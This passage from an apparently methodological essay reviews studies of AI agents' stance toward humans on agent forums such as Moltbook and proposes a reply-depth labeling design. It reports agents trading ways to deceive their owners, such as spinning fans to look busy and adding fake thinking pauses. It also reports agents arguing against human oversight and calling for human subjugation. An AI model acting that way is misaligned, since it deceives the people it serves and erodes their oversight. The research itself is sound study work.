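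One alternative is to estimate all the stances in a thread together. *Modeling Content and Context with Deep Relational Learning* (2020) did this for 1,230 online debates on topics such as abortion and gun control. Its model combined the text of each post with the assumptions that a reply's agreement or disagreement with a post should match the stances of the two, and that an author's posts should be consistent with each other. Assuming consistent authors makes sense for abortion debates, but in a study of escalation it would partly rule out the change the researcher is looking for, an agent gradually turning against humans. It's safer to show the labeler the whole chain above a reply and ask directly for the reply's stance toward humans, using the multiplication rule as a check.

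Many comments have no stance to carry over. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.6 percent of the relations between comments and posts were not argumentative. A comment that ignores its parent and doesn't mention humans needs the label "no stance", which differs from a neutral opinion.

### Twenty-one to one

*Agents in the Wild* counted 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92 percent of all posts) and 646 anti-human posts (0.47 percent) in Moltbook's first days, a ratio of about 21 to 1. It described the anti-human posts as often satirical.

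The paper doesn't include the keyword lists behind this count, so readers can't tell whether a post such as "my human gave me a new tool today" counts as pro-human. It does include a caveat that keyword matching may count too many or too few posts.

*Agents in the Wild* probably undercounts anti-human posts. It found only 646 in total, yet the agent Hackerclaw posted "No more humans" 4,535 times during the period it covers. Either its data lack most of Hackerclaw's posts or its keywords missed the slogans. Including these posts would lower the ratio from 21 to about 3. There is a good case for leaving out one account's spam, but a ratio that depends so heavily on one account is weak evidence of what agents in general think of humans.

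### Generalizations about humans

Xu and his coauthors looked more narrowly at what agents claim when they generalize about humans. They started with 1,084,831 posts from the Observatory Archive, exported on April 9, 2026. Searching for sentences that mention humans and look like generalizations ("humans tend to...", "why do humans always...") and removing promotional and cryptocurrency posts left 17,343 candidates. They gave GPT-5.1 each sentence along with its post, and it classified 10,943 of the sentences as generalizations about humans.

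In each ten-day period, between 40 and 46 percent of these judgments were negative. GPT-5.1 also sorted the sentences by topic, and slightly fewer than half (5,248) evaluated humans on one of four dimensions. The percentages below are shares of those 5,248.

| Dimension | All | Negative | Positive | Typical negative claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 68.5% | 53.4% | 9.6% | Humans are too slow and inattentive to check agents' work |
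| Autonomy | 13.2% | 8.2% | 1.5% | Humans think they are free but are predictable |
| Morality | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.8% | Humans demand values from agents that they don't live by |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 4.5% | 2.9% | Humans expect service and give no care in return |

The paper attributes the range of 40 to 46 percent to the four dimensions, but their negative column adds up to 73 percent. The range only makes sense for all 10,943 sentences. The 5,695 sentences outside the four dimensions mostly describe humans without judging them, as in "Humans crave attention", and 85 percent of those are neutral.

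The 40 to 46 percent counts only sentences that GPT-5.1 had already classed as generalizations about humans, so it doesn't contradict the ratio of 21 to 1. Such sentences are rare. Negative ones would appear in less than half a percent of the posts in the archive, even if each came from a different post. This is close to the anti-human share of 0.47 percent in *Agents in the Wild*, though the two methods would probably pick out different posts.

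An agent can thank its owner warmly without making any claim about humans in general. A keyword search could count such a post as pro-human, but the post would never enter the other data set. Agents may well be fond of their owners but unimpressed by humans as a group.

An agent can also judge humans negatively without taking an unfavorable stance toward them. One of the paper's examples of a negative claim about competence is "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory," which an agent could write in a post about helping its owner remember where a fact came from. The competence claims become more worrying when agents use them to argue against human oversight. Xu and his coauthors found that many do, but they don't report how many.

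The labels seem fairly good. Three students who had never read Moltbook posts labeled 280 sentences, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority 90 percent of the time on whether a sentence generalized about humans (a kappa of 0.63). When both chose the same dimension, they agreed 88 percent of the time on whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative. The ten most prolific authors wrote only 17 percent of the negative sentences on the four dimensions, so a handful of accounts can't explain the result. But all the sentences come from posts, at depth 0, so they can't show how stance changes with reply depth.

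### Supportive replies and borrowed insults

*How Agents Represent Humans* also has the best published examples of agents agreeing with each other against humans. The researchers searched for posts hostile to humans, read the results and found four recurring themes:

- manipulating one's owner,
- dismissing human oversight as slow or merely for show,
- treating humans as obsolete, and
- calling for their subjugation or extinction.

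They then collected comments that supported such posts.

In one example, an agent describes spinning its computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner enters the room, so the owner will think the agent is working hard. Five agents respond with admiration. One says it adds a calculated pause before answering complex requests, because instant replies "feel cheap". Another suggests "fake thinking time" for agents without hardware. The exchange is cheerful, and a toxicity classifier would flag little in it, although the agents are trading ways to deceive people.

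These examples show that the pattern in the invented thread occurs, at least in part, but not how often. Because the researchers looked for supportive comments, they didn't count the agents that objected or changed the subject. Not all the comments they chose are clear endorsements. Under the post about human validation, one is the half-agreement described above and another mostly summarizes the post.

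*Agents in the Wild* reports rates for responses to "attack posts", a group that includes scams and hidden instructions as well as anti-human rhetoric. Of these responses, 7.5 percent were defensive, such as warnings or reports, 4.9 percent complied with the attack, and 17.0 percent engaged with it as philosophy. An agent that discusses a manifesto philosophically may support it, oppose it or just enjoy the topic, so this last category doesn't show the agent's stance toward humans.

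Xu and his coauthors also tested whether dehumanizing words spread. They found 36 posts that used words such as "meatbags" and had comments. Commenters used the same family of words under 11 of those posts (31 percent), but with so few posts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 47 percent. Five of these commenters hadn't used any of those words before.

This is weak evidence that the words spread from one agent to another. A commenter might repeat "meatbags" to object to it, and the researchers don't compare the reuse rate with how often such words appear under other posts. The claim that the five commenters were new to these words is also weakly supported, because the archive lacks comments for most posts that received any, and the five may have used the words there. The researchers call the test an initial probe and don't claim it shows a causal effect.

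### Where anti-human posts concentrate

Jiang and colleagues give the best indication of which topics attract anti-human posts, although their "manipulative" level mixes anti-human rhetoric with other kinds of manipulation. Posts at this level made up 16.6 percent of the Viewpoint category, which covers abstract opinions about power, philosophy and aesthetics, and 11.6 percent of Socializing, compared with 6.7 percent of all posts.

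Most political posts weren't safe, but only about 36 were manipulative, or 5.8 percent of all political posts. Looking for anti-human content mainly in political communities would miss nearly all of it.

However, the shares for Viewpoint and Socializing can't both be right. Together they would amount to about 3,170 manipulative posts, but the whole data set contains only 2,977. Hackerclaw may also have distorted the topic figures, because its slogans included "united", one of the most frequent words in the Socializing category. Much of the apparent concentration there could therefore come from one account.

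A measured trend can still come from a change in topic. If a thread drifts from the nature of consciousness to file formats, anti-human comments will probably become rarer even if no agent has changed its opinion.

### The two camps on Chirper.ai

The oldest measurements of stance are the average scores per agent on Chirper.ai, described earlier. Because the distribution of these scores had two peaks, near −1 and +1, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* concluded that the agents were polarized about humans.

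The peaks may partly result from averaging only a few posts per agent. If an agent has written only one post with a clear opinion of humans, its average is automatically −1 or +1. If every agent were equally likely to praise or criticize humans in each such post, all agents with one post would be at the extremes, but only about one in 500 agents with ten posts would be. The study's analysis of political leanings included only agents with at least five political posts, but the study describes no such minimum for posts about humans.

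The agents' starting descriptions seem to have mattered more than the other agents they were connected to. A model that read only an agent's description predicted which side the agent was on with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 80 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of connected agents raised the score to 83. This small gain could mean that agents influenced each other or that they followed others with similar opinions.

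These results come from much weaker models and are now mainly of historical interest. The method is also unsuitable for threads because GPT-4o Mini received only the text of each post. It would probably have labeled a reply like "Exactly" irrelevant, which would have excluded the reply from the analysis.

### Measuring stance at each depth

No published study of an agent forum appears to report stance toward humans at each reply depth. Chakraborty and colleagues plotted several measures for Moltbook comments by order of arrival, but stance wasn't one of them. *Agents in the Wild* came close, since it searched posts and comments for pro-human and anti-human keywords and also calculated the depth of every comment, but it didn't combine the two. Doing so would be quick, though hard to trust with keywords. Only 0.09 percent of its 345,580 comments, around 310, were at depth 3 or deeper. (The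 paper calls this depth 2, because it gives comments on a post a depth of 0.)

A better study would first choose threads whose opening post is about humans in general. It should choose them by the post alone, because searching the comments for anti-human language would favor threads that had already turned hostile. A second sample, drawn at random from all threads, would show how often agents bring up humans under posts about something else.

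From each chosen thread, the researcher would draw one chain of replies that reaches depth 4 and label every message in it, so that comments at different depths come from the same conversation. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) also sampled by depth, using human threads from the Chinese platform Weibo, to keep its data from consisting mostly of shallow comments.

Finding enough chains is the main obstacle. Only 1.4 percent of the posts that Xu and his coauthors searched contained a candidate sentence about humans. If the same share applied to the 2,345 or so Passau threads that reach depth 3, only about 30 would be suitable. The much larger Konstanz crawl is a better source, and a broader definition of a post about humans would also help.

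With 600 chains from different threads, the average change in stance from depth 1 to depth 4 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 points on the five-point scale if individual changes have a standard deviation of one point. That is small enough to detect even slight hardening. Contempt and toxicity are yes-or-no labels for rarer events, so measuring them takes more data. If 5 percent of comments are contemptuous at both depths, the margin for the change is ±2.5 percentage points with 600 chains, and reducing it to ±1 percentage point would take about 3,650 chains.

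Human raters would answer four separate questions about each message:

1. Does it agree with its parent, disagree or do neither?
2. What is its stance toward humans as a group, from −2 to +2, or does it have none?
3. Does it treat humans as inferior or worthless?
4. Is it rude or insulting?

For the first three questions, the raters need to see the whole chain above the message but nothing below it. They should judge only the message itself. Yue and Vance gave their labelers the same instruction when they included the parent message. A complaint about one owner shouldn't count as a stance toward humans unless the writer generalizes from it.

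Three people can label all 3,000 messages in 600 chains of five. For larger samples, a language model becomes useful, and the researcher can then use the human labels to correct the model's, as described earlier. The researcher needs to check the model's accuracy at each depth because most stance data sets contain few deep replies. *MT2-CSD* (2025) describes an earlier collection in which only 6.3 percent of examples had more than three rounds of replies.

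Researchers can also test whether the labeler uses the chain properly by moving replies under a parent with the opposite stance. The label of a reply such as "Exactly" should change, while a reply that states its own opinion of humans should keep its label. If the label of the opinionated reply changes too, the labeler is assigning the parent's stance to replies that don't share it, which would make agents seem more unanimous than they are.

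Stance, contempt and toxicity should each have a separate curve, drawn from the same chains and starting at depth 1 to exclude opening posts that people may have planted. The share of comments with no stance should also have its own curve. If more agents drift off topic as the thread deepens, counting their comments as zeros in the average would make the thread look friendlier toward humans, even if the agents still discussing humans had become more hostile.
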